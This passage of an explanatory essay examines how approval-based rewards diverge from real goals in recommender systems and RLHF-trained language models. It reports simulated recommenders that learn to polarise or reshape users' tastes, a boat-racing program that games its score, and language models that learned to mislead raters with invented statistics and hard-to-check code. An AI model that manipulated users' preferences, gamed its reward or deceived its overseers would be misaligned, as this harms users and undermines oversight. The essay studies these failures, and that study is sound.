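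It would give no warning before then, because the person stays whether their satisfaction is 1 or 5. In a real population, people differ in what else they could do with their time and money, so some would leave earlier as their satisfaction fell. That makes retention informative on average, but it is an imprecise measure of how much the remaining members enjoy themselves. People also stay because someone else in the household uses the account or because they forget to cancel, and they sometimes leave happy because they have seen everything they wanted to.

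Retention is also too slow and too general to train on directly. A renewal follows a month of recommendations and depends on things like the price, so it is weak evidence about any one recommendation. Pan and colleagues call optimising retention alone impractical. They use retention to guide their choice of a faster proxy. They repeatedly form a hypothesis about what satisfies members, write a new reward formula, train a policy on it and run an A/B test.

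Pan and colleagues' account of these tests is the most useful evidence on whether the reply works. They often find that a model that predicts the proxy more accurately on past data produces flat or even worse results on measures of long-term satisfaction once members use it. They take this as a sign that the reward formula doesn't fully match satisfaction, and they adjust the formula until the improved model also does better with members. So the tests do catch failures that viewing data would miss. But they catch them often, which shows that the proxy and satisfaction diverge again as the models get better at optimising the proxy.

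*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, a Google study of a platform with billions of users, takes a similar approach. The researchers looked for patterns of short-term behaviour that predicted whether people would visit more often over the next five months, comparing only people who initially visited equally often. They then used those patterns as rewards. This is better than rewarding clicks because it reflects behaviour over a longer period. But people can open an app out of habit, just as they can let an episode run on, so more frequent visits can be as ambiguous as longer sessions.

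Feedback can also arrive late or never. A member may take weeks to finish a series, and Netflix can't wait that long to update its policy, so Pan and colleagues train models to predict whether the member will finish and what thumb they would give. Predicted approval can again differ from actual approval. Netflix can eventually check whether a member finished, but it can't check the predicted thumb of a member who never gives one. In the invented example, a model trained only on the thumbs given would predict that 88% of the comedy's viewers liked it. Pan and colleagues say that predictions can help adjust for bias in who gives feedback, but Netflix would first need to learn something about the silent viewers, for instance by surveying a random sample of them.

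The industry also uses surveys. They produce far less data than viewing does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out when viewing is a fair guide, instead of optimising the answers. If people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, viewing time is probably a reasonable proxy for that kind of programme. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the programmes are probably both valuable and hard to stop watching. A service could also ask how long people had meant to watch. In the table's third row, a person who wanted 5 episodes watched 8, and the extra 3 are a measure of moreishness. Minimising that figure would be a mistake, though, because it is also zero for someone who never opens the service.

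A survey can correct a wrong inference from viewers' behaviour, but only for the people surveyed and the time at which they answer. The 80 viewers who passed over the documentary can say only whether they expect to like it. The 42 who enjoyed the comedy may answer differently the next morning than they did right after the film. By the time a service compares how many members have stayed, months of recommendations may have changed what those members like.

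## Can a recommender change the approval it is trained on?

A recommender can alter its own feedback in two ways. It can change the rating a viewer gives a film without changing how much the viewer enjoyed it, which makes the data inaccurate. Experiments with real people support this effect. It can also change what the viewer wants to watch, in which case the ratings may be accurate but reflect tastes the system has changed. The evidence that training can favour changing viewers' tastes comes mostly from simulations.

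### Ratings move towards the prediction on screen

Many services display a predicted rating beside a film. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, tested whether seeing this prediction affects the ratings people give. They asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to re-rate films they had rated before. Some users saw no prediction. Others saw a "predicted" rating that was really their own earlier rating, either unchanged or moved up or down by one point.

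Users were fairly consistent when they re-rated films without seeing a prediction. The lecture slides *Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009) put their consistency at about 60%. When the displayed prediction was too high, users tended to rate the film higher than before, and when it was too low, they tended to rate it lower. They had some ability to detect manipulated predictions, but their ratings still moved. An accurate prediction made users more consistent, possibly because it also influenced their ratings, but in a harmless direction.

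These users were recalling films they had seen some time ago, so they may have relied on the number only because they didn't remember the films well. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ruled out that explanation in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* by having people rate a programme they had just watched. The researchers were looking for anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to a recently seen number.

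In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known television comedy, about 24 minutes long, and rated it from one to five stars. A control group of 29 saw no predicted rating. The others saw an invented prediction of 1.5 or 4.5 stars, some before the episode and some afterwards, when it could affect only their judgement and not the viewing itself. The researchers also varied how reliable the system seemed. Some viewers read that "our recommender system" expected them to give this rating, and others read that the prediction was tentative and came from a system at an early stage of development.

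A second experiment used predictions from a working recommender, which the researchers then biased upwards or downwards, and a third used jokes. Ratings moved significantly towards the displayed numbers, and the effect was roughly continuous over a range of distortions. The researchers could also separate the pull of the number itself from the effect of the system's apparent reliability. The full study appeared in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

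Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that viewers' preferences are malleable, but their measurements support only the narrower claim that ratings are malleable. Two people can enjoy a comedy equally and rate it differently, and a rating taken right after the episode can't show whether either person will want to watch more comedies next month.

### Better accuracy from the same predictions

Even if anchoring changes only the recorded rating, it can mislead the people who run the system. Suppose a viewer would rate a film 3 without seeing a prediction, but the service displays a prediction of 4, and the viewer moves 30% of the way towards it (an invented figure) and records 3.3. The prediction's measured error falls from 1 to 0.7, although the prediction is as wrong as before.

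If the goal is the viewer's unprompted rating, the display reduces the gap between prediction and approval from 1 point to 0.7, but creates a gap of 0.3 between approval and the goal. The service can measure only the first gap, so its measured error falls even though the prediction is as far from the goal as before.

If every viewer moved their rating 30% of the way toward the prediction they saw, every measured error would shrink by 30%, and so would the root-mean-square error. That is three times the improvement for which Netflix paid $1 million. Entrants to the Netflix Prize couldn't benefit from this, because the members whose ratings they were predicting had never seen their predictions. But the same shift can make a service look more accurate if it measures its accuracy on ratings people give after seeing its predictions.

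Anchoring also slows the correction of mistakes, because the ratings go back into training. Suppose the viewer watches a series of similar films, would rate each one 3, and the system moves its prediction halfway towards each recorded rating:

| Film | Prediction if the viewer ignores the display | Prediction if the viewer moves 30% towards it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.65 |
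| 3 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 3.27 |

The error still fades, but by the fourth film it is more than twice as large as it would have been without anchoring. Sami similarly concludes from the MovieLens experiment that manipulation of the displayed ratings can partly sustain itself.

An engineer who knew that the viewer's rating had moved 30% of the way toward the prediction of 4 could recover the original rating: (3.3 − 0.3 × 4) / 0.7 = 3. But another viewer might move only 10% and record 3.1, which the same correction would turn into 2.7. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls correcting ratings afterwards "very problematic", most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and between items. Changing the display works better. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* compared several designs and found that graphical displays led to less bias than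 numerical ones, although no design removed it. Part of the bias arose because the prediction and the viewer's rating used compatible scales. This may be a small advantage of Netflix's pairing of a percentage match with thumbs.

### Why would training favour a change in taste?

A preference shift, which is a change the system causes in what a person wants, would be more serious, because no change to the display would recover the person's earlier answer. Whether training favours such a shift depends largely on how far into the future training counts rewards.

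Suppose a service recommends one title each evening for ten evenings and earns a point whenever the viewer finishes it. The viewer would finish a documentary half the time and an episode of a reality show 30% of the time. Each reality episode the service recommends raises the chance of finishing the next one by 10 percentage points, up to a limit of 90%, while documentaries change nothing. Two plans then give these averages:

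| Plan | Titles finished | Titles finished if tastes had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary every evening | 5 | 5 |
| Reality show every evening | 6.9 | 3 |

A system rewarded only for tonight's result always picks the documentary, because its 50% is higher than the reality show's 30%. A system rewarded for the ten-evening total does better with the reality show, which loses a little on the first two evenings but gains from the fourth onwards, once the viewer has become easier to please. Discounting later rewards weakens the incentive to pick the reality show, and the documentary is the better choice if each evening counts for less than about 71% of the one before.

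Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes are easier to serve than others. A service may have more material for them, and people who strongly like one kind of content may engage more than people with mild interests. They also point out that a system with a short horizon can still change people. In the example, watching many documentaries might well increase the viewer's interest in them. Training on tonight's result neither selects recommendations for that effect nor prevents it.

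### Can a short horizon be relied on?

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that keeping the horizon short can fail as a safeguard even if nobody changes the reward. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better, or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. Krueger et al. call the incentive to change users hidden if the learning procedure doesn't respond to it, and revealed if it does.

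The researchers tested this with a game in which a program chooses one of two moves each round. One move earns half a point more now but costs a full point in the next round. Always taking the quick gain earns −0.5 per round, and always forgoing it earns 0. They trained programs to maximise only the current round's score, so a program that worked as intended would take the quick gain. Ordinary training nearly always produced programs that did so.

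They then added an outer loop, a second training procedure that runs around the first. It ran many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with duplicates of the best. Copies that happened to pass up the immediate gain scored better, so the outer loop duplicated them. With large populations, the programs often gave up present reward for future reward, although each was still trained only on present reward.

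A program can fail the test even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed in three of five runs even though the researchers had set its weight on future rewards to zero. If a program usually repeats its last move, most of the rounds in which it forgoes the quick gain will follow rounds in which it also did so. Those rounds have higher rewards because of the previous move, but the algorithm attributes the benefit to the current one.

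Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender. Showing a simulated user an article increased that user's interest in the topic, and users who were shown articles they disliked came back less often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. A change in the mix of users can raise approval even if nobody's taste changes, because a service's average rating goes up when the people who are hard to please leave.

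The outer loop made the changes larger only for recommenders more than 60% accurate. Below that level it made them smaller, perhaps because weak recommenders couldn't respond to the incentive. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating each program through different copies of the environment, so that any change one program made would benefit another. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

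Netflix's method has a similar structure, but engineers run the outer loop. They test which reward formula for a short-horizon policy leads to better long-term satisfaction. A formula that happened to favour titles that made members easier to please could do well in such a test, because each group of members keeps the same policy throughout and the policy benefits from any change in them. This is an inference from the structure, and nothing Netflix has published shows that it has happened. Engineers also try far fewer formulas than an automated procedure does, and they can reject one whose effects they dislike.

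### Learning to polarise simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues' news recommender was meant to have a short horizon. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied one that was rewarded over a whole session. They define "user tampering" as a recommender manipulating a person's opinions through its suggestions as part of maximising long-term engagement. By their test, a policy exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later preferences.

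Their simulation had five readers, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three news sources. The "strong left" reader began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever the program recommended an article from the opposing side, the reader became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans simplified this rule from research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation.

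The program made 30 recommendations to each reader and earned a reward for clicks. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the readers' politics. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these readers rarely clicked. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and it used the same strategy on readers it had not been trained on. The centrist reader had no opposing side and couldn't be polarised, so the program recommended centrist articles.

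A rough calculation shows the gain. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate would bring 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to take the reader to the 75% limit (a number assumed here for illustration), they would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever had done best. It earned a similar reward, although it showed readers opposing articles only by chance. Deliberately polarising readers therefore added little to the trained program's reward, yet the program learned to do it in repeated training runs. A company that compared the two systems on clicks alone would have had almost no reason to prefer either.

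The result depends on the rule about opposing articles, which the researchers built into an environment they describe as highly abstracted. The result shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect when one exists, but not how strong the effect is in real readers, whose opinions also depend on many things besides a news feed.

### Measuring a shift before it happens

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate how a recommender would shift users' preferences before they release it. They train a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose. The model infers each person's current preferences and predicts how these would change under a new recommendation policy. Designers can then compare the predicted change with one they consider safe.

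They suggest two such benchmarks: the person's initial preferences, and the preferences the person would develop if recommendations were random, which they use as a stand-in for having no recommender. A policy scores well on a benchmark if people with those preferences would also have valued the items the policy chose.

They tested the idea on simulated users, since nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, for a recommender with a short horizon, one with a long horizon, and a long-horizon one whose reward included both benchmarks:

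| Preferences used to judge the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those formed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first row shows what an ordinary engagement measure records, and the long-horizon system clearly does best on it. Judged by users' initial preferences, however, that system's recommendations had slightly negative value. Adding the benchmarks to the reward corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, which is fair relative to the short-horizon system, but the loss is about 30% relative to the long-horizon system that a company might otherwise deploy.

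Carroll and colleagues calculated these scores with full access to the rules governing the simulated users. A real service would have to rely on its learned model. When they used such a model to evaluate the long-horizon system, they estimated a score of 1.28 by initial preferences, while the true score was −0.08. The estimates still ranked the systems correctly, with the long-horizon system last.

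The design of the simulated users also made it more likely that a recommender would change their preferences. Users tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see, a rule adapted from an economic theory. Those with certain tastes also made more predictable choices, so they were easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this.

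Neither benchmark fully captures what makes a change good. A system that kept everyone's tastes unchanged would score well on the first, but most people don't want that from a film service. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons. A recommender that kept scoring its suggestions against that person's old interests would continue to leave out the articles they now wanted.

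### What is known about deployed recommenders?

The incentive argument matters most for services that train over long horizons. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally aimed at users' current desires, but that training for long-term engagement was becoming more common. They mention work led by YouTube and Meta, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to integrate recommenders based on reinforcement learning. The Google study described earlier rewarded signs that users would visit more often months later, while Netflix's policy takes one decision at a time, so readers can't tell from the label "reinforcement learning" how far ahead a system's reward extends.

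It is also hard to tell a change in taste from other effects of a recommendation. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment on MovieLens that randomised recommendations film by film for each user. The researchers also asked users what they expected of films they had not seen. This let them separate two ways a recommendation might lead someone to watch a film, by bringing it to their attention or by giving them information about how good it is.

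Viewing habits can change without a change in taste. A viewer who starts watching Korean thrillers after several recommendations may always have been inclined to like them and only just learned that they exist. In viewing records, this looks the same as a change in taste. The survey of Twitter users by Milli and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it measured what people thought of posts an algorithm had chosen, not whether months of such posts had changed their views.

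Other research with people supports parts of the mechanism. Bail and colleagues studied the effect of seeing opposing views, and Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people find a false news story more believable after being exposed to it. Both suggest that what a feed contains can change what people believe, but neither shows that a recommender has learned to select material because of that effect. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

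A direct test would randomly assign people to a short-horizon or a long-horizon recommender for several months and measure their tastes outside the service, for instance with films that neither system had recommended. If both groups changed equally, exposure to the material would be a more likely cause than the longer horizon. A difference between the groups would support the incentive argument, especially if the long-horizon group moved towards tastes that are easier to serve. A test lasting a few weeks could miss a slow change, so if it found no effect, that would be weak evidence against a shift over years.

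The anchoring experiments show that a recommender's display can change the ratings it later learns from. The simulations show that training can favour shifting users' preferences when users are easy to influence and the reward extends far enough into the future, and that a short horizon doesn't always prevent this. The claim that a deployed film service has learned to shift its viewers' tastes in this way is an inference from those simulations. It is plausible enough to justify testing, but the simulations can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because their designers chose how easily the users would change.

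## What is the intended goal when the task is vague?

To say that approval has missed the goal, we need some idea of the goal that doesn't depend on approval. This is easy for a backflip, even though the task is vague. Almost everyone would agree, on reflection, that a backflip needs a full backward rotation and an upright landing. These criteria don't specify how straight or smooth the flip should be, but a movement that fails to meet either of them isn't a successful backflip, even if an observer approved of the clip.

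People who judge a backflip are assessing the flip itself, not their own tastes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and give the 2017 robot experiments as an example. An observer who finds gymnastics boring can still tell a good flip from a bad one, and two observers who disagree about a clip can rewatch the landing.

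A film recommendation is meant to suit one person, who may judge it differently at different times, as the DVD rental study suggests. Suppose a viewer, Anna, could score films out of ten in four ways: how much she wants to watch them when choosing, how much she enjoys them while watching, what she thinks of them the next morning, and how she would judge the choice on calm reflection. The scores here are invented:

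| Film | When choosing | While watching | Next morning | On reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Documentary | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Dull thriller with an exciting thumbnail | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| What she would have picked without the service | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The comedy is the best choice by the first two standards and the documentary by the last two. Averaging the scores wouldn't settle which is better, because someone would have to choose the weights. But the thriller scores lower than the comedy by every standard, so a recommendation can be a mistake even if there is no single goal.

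### Do people have true values for a proxy to miss?

Accounts of Goodhart's law usually compare the proxy with a fixed set of true values. In the post *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner argues that people have no such set. A person is a physical system, and anyone who wants to infer her values has to decide how to model her, how to extend the model to new situations, and what to do when she says different things at different times. Different reasonable decisions lead to different values, and Steiner sees no reason to treat one set as true and the others as approximations to it. A model fitted to what Anna clicks would produce something like her first column, while a survey the next day would produce the third.

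In the usual picture, which Steiner calls Absolute Goodhart, a system that learns values has to hit one tiny target, and any miss does serious harm under enough optimisation, so the project seems doomed. His alternative, Relative Goodhart, compares inferred values only with other inferred values. Several models of Anna's tastes would agree about ordinary films, because they all have to fit the same viewing records, but might disagree widely about a film unlike anything she has seen. A system that searches hard for a high score under one model is likely to find such a film. One of the models could be right about it on the absolute view, but Steiner thinks there may be no right answer, because the idea that Anna has a preference stops making sense for such a film. He sees this as a reason to avoid such cases.

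Relative Goodhart also changes what counts as bad behaviour. A system can behave badly by modelling people in a way they object to, by resolving conflicts between models in a way they dislike, or by bringing about situations in which it no longer makes sense to say they have preferences. Anna might want the service to go by what she thinks in the morning instead of what she clicks late at night. Steiner calls a wish like this a meta-preference. Inferring meta-preferences also requires a model of the person, so the argument is circular, which Steiner admits and considers acceptable. The circularity is easier to accept when people state such wishes plainly than when a system has to guess them.

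The two pictures agree in easy cases. One of Steiner's examples is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI trained a program to maximise its score. The program learned to circle endlessly, picking up bonuses, and never finished the race. The programmers were wrong about what the score would lead to. We can see this without a theory of value, and the same is true of the grasping hand.

A reader of Steiner's first post replied that Goodhart's law doesn't require true values to exist. The reader saw the law as an impossibility result, which is stronger when it holds even under favourable assumptions. If optimising a proxy goes wrong even when true values exist, dropping that assumption can't remove the difficulty and may make it worse. The reader also thought Steiner had shown only that good values are hard to infer, not that there are none.

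The reply is right that a film service can't excuse recommending the thriller by saying that Anna has no true values. It is less clear that the lack of true values makes the task harder, because more answers are acceptable when no single one is correct. Steiner describes the aim as landing "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values" that one could attribute to a person. A service could defend either the comedy or the documentary. Choosing between them is harder, because more data of the same kind would only make the figures in each column more precise.

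### Can considered approval be the goal itself?

Another response is to stop looking for a goal behind approval. In 2014 Paul Christiano, later the first author of the backflip paper, proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines the rating more concretely as what the overseer would say if the agent asked about the action instead of taking it.

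Christiano's case rests partly on the effects of human error. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction, whereas he expects an agent whose apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly merely to do careless work, which people would soon notice. Designers also don't have to settle every question in advance, because the overseer can judge new situations as they arise, including proposals to change how the agent makes decisions. The overseer rates actions without having to evaluate the whole future that follows from them.

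This proposal differs from training on clips or thumbs. Let A again be the observer's approval, and A* the approval the same observer would give after considering the action at length. If A* is the goal, the gap between approval and goal becomes A − A*. The people who watched the grasping hand approved of the clip, but they would have said no if asked beforehand whether the hand should move in front of the camera without touching the object. Under this proposal, the hand's behaviour is therefore still a failure, if the question describes the action accurately.

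An overseer can still misjudge an action after long thought. In chess, an approval-directed agent plays moves that its overseer thinks are good, even if it could have found better ones. Christiano suggests letting the overseer consult the agent so that together they can oversee a slightly more capable agent, and then repeating the process. A critic objected that an agent searching through long plans could find one whose description would brainwash the overseer into approving it. Such manipulation is harder when the overseer rates single actions, but the overseer also needs to be more capable than the process that proposes the actions.

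The overseer's ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has a 99% chance of getting a 1, so the agent drives across.

The phrase "at length" is also a problem. Christiano worries that very long reflection could change what a person cares about, and prefers a few hours of thought under ordinary conditions. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which of the person's judgements should count, just as someone has to pick a column for Anna.

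### What if the system can change the standard?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, because people form them from their values and reasons, influenced by other people and by what is available. A system could aim at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew more or thought harder. This would help if Anna chose the thriller because of its thumbnail, but not if someone's values had changed without their becoming better informed, as can happen in an addictive environment.

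*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly construct their preferences while using a system. High satisfaction can therefore mean that a service has respected what its users want or that it has shaped what they want.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight standards for systems that can change a person's preferences, and find flaws in all of them. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but then rates each further one at +100 because his preferences have changed. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them scores the same after two exposures and higher from the third onwards.

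Four of the eight standards roughly match Anna's columns:

| Judgement that counts | Nearest film standard | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person's initial one | Wish when choosing | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The one at each moment | Enjoyment while watching | Rewards converting Bob if the system has three steps or more |
| The final one | Verdict the next morning | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
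| One chosen as authoritative | Judgement on reflection | Somebody has to choose it |

Carroll and colleagues say RLHF comes closest to using the final judgement, because observers compare behaviours after seeing them. Relying on people's initial judgements can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. His initial judgement implies that an assistant should push him into that life and keep him in it.

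We can't tell from the numbers alone that converting Bob is wrong, because the same numbers could describe something good. For example, a reluctant pupil might dislike a first music lesson and later be glad of every lesson.

Carroll and colleagues also consider letting a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every judgement the person could come to hold. If Anna's columns represent those judgements, the documentary passes because it scores at least as well in each column as the film she would have picked without the service. The comedy fails because it scores lower than that film in the column for the next morning. If Anna had wanted the documentary even slightly less when choosing, the service could have recommended none of the three. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may often leave a system with no permitted action.

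Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead judge a system by standards suited to its role and agreed by the people it affects. For a film service, these might include describing films honestly, respecting limits that viewers set, and not reshaping their tastes for its own convenience. Such standards don't determine whether Anna should watch the comedy or the documentary. People can still disagree about them, for example about when a thumbnail becomes misleading, but they can do so without first working out what Anna truly wants.

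### Three tests that need no true values

Three tests can show that approval has gone wrong without anyone having to know a person's true values:

- The information test: would the observer withdraw approval on learning what happened?
- The hindsight test: does the observer's own later judgement reverse the approval?
- The criterion test: did the behaviour break a criterion that the people involved had agreed on?

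The grasping hand fails the information test, because observers who saw the scene from the side would withdraw their approval. It also fails the criterion test, because it didn't grasp the object, which was the task. The hindsight test may miss the failure, because an observer who thought about the same clip a week later, without seeing another angle, would probably still approve.

Suppose Anna gives the comedy a thumbs-up when it ends, but the next morning wishes she had watched something else. The recommendation fails the hindsight test. It passes the information test, since she saw the whole film and the service had described it accurately. It also passes the criterion test, unless it broke a limit she had set, such as no comedies on weeknights.

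The case against the film is therefore weaker than the case against the hand. Anna may just have woken up with a headache, and her opinion in the morning doesn't automatically outrank the one she had the night before. It would be more serious if she regretted most of the comedies she gave a thumbs-up, and still regretted them weeks later. A service that trains on those ratings would then be optimising something she rejects.

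The information test and the hindsight test can both fail if the system changes a person's preferences. After his preferences have changed, Bob may learn exactly what the system did and be grateful for it. The system would still have broken an agreed rule against changing people's beliefs to increase engagement, but only if somebody had thought of that rule beforehand. Later judgements are better evidence when the system has had little chance to influence them.

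### When does an incomplete proxy do harm?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by a list of attributes that a person values. The proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

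Their example is a content recommender with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, which represents limits such as users' attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. With an invented starting point, and zero as the lowest level of each attribute, optimisation could go like this:

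| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest total value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises at first, then falls below its starting level while the proxy keeps rising.

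Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a general condition, compactness. Roughly, it holds if, for any level of value, every large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. When it holds, optimising any incomplete proxy can push total value below any level, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It doesn't show that a proxy will do harm in practice, because the neglected attributes might reach their minimum before things become worse than they were at the start. It also excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible score, although proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes two other conditions:

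- Minimal balance: in every best achievable state, some neglected attribute is above its minimum. A state that maximises the proxy is then never the best one.
- Actual balance: some neglected attribute is above its minimum now, and every achievable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start.

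The recommender in the table meets both. With diversity at zero, the other attributes could reach at most about 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3, below the starting value of 18. If the total had started at 10, actual balance would not hold. Maximising the proxy would then improve the total to 14.1, though short of the possible 20.

Neither of Neth's conditions requires a unique true utility function. Minimal balance requires only a view about which states are best, and actual balance requires only a ranking, which can leave some pairs of states unranked. Anna's four standards differ on whether the comedy is better than the documentary. But any service with no variety might be worse than her current one by all four standards. If so, maximising a proxy that ignores variety would eventually harm her whichever standard counts, so Steiner's doubts about true values don't remove the problem.

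The conditions also help explain why approval was a harmless proxy for the simulated backflip. Approval left out motor strain, but that would matter only in a physical robot.

These results show where optimisation ends up but not how soon it gets there. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires knowing the direction of change but not its exact size. Even the direction can be hard to see, because effects may be delayed or have other causes. Anna may notice the next morning that she regrets watching a comedy, but a gradual loss of variety in what she watches could take years to become obvious.

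## Does the same failure appear in language models trained on approval?

Many questions people ask a language model have a right answer, so researchers can check directly whether the answers people approve of are correct, which nobody can do for Anna's choice of film.

### From clips to answers

The method used to train the backflip works on text with few changes. Developers first train a text-predicting model further on examples of good answers. They then apply RLHF, usually with the same Bradley–Terry formula, but observers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt instead of pairs of clips. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe this way of learning a reward as standard.

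Approval is now one reward among several. In programming, for example, software can run tests on a program the model wrote and reward the model if the program passes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's reward signals have to cover, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its guidelines and whether users like the answers. The post gives no weights, so readers can't tell how much of the total reward comes from approval.

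Automatic checks are proxies too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming tests that accept some wrong programs. A faulty test accepts the same wrong program every time, whereas a tired rater's mistakes vary from day to day. Zhang audited the rewarded programs that had been flagged as false passes and confirmed real errors in about 48% of them. Two replications gave 45% and 63%. Developers can't write such tests for tactful replies or personal advice, so they still depend on people's judgement for those tasks.

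A language model can also influence its observer in ways that the robot hand and the film service can't. The robot hand could change only what the camera showed, and a film service chooses and presents titles. A language model writes to the observer, so its answer can include an argument that the answer is correct. The observer's message may also reveal what they already believe, and the model can then agree with it.

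### More approval without more right answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both correctness and approval before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Raters didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

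The team trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. It instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly tried simple cases. This substitute agreed with raters almost as closely as raters agreed with each other.

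| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns are false-positive rates. Wen and colleagues calculated both rates on the same questions, those the model got wrong both before and after training. Accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, reports a drop of 1.8 points for the reading model with the general reward.

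The raters made at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The model presented wrong answers differently after RLHF. Before, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs it wrote also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often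 failed the first test a rater tried.

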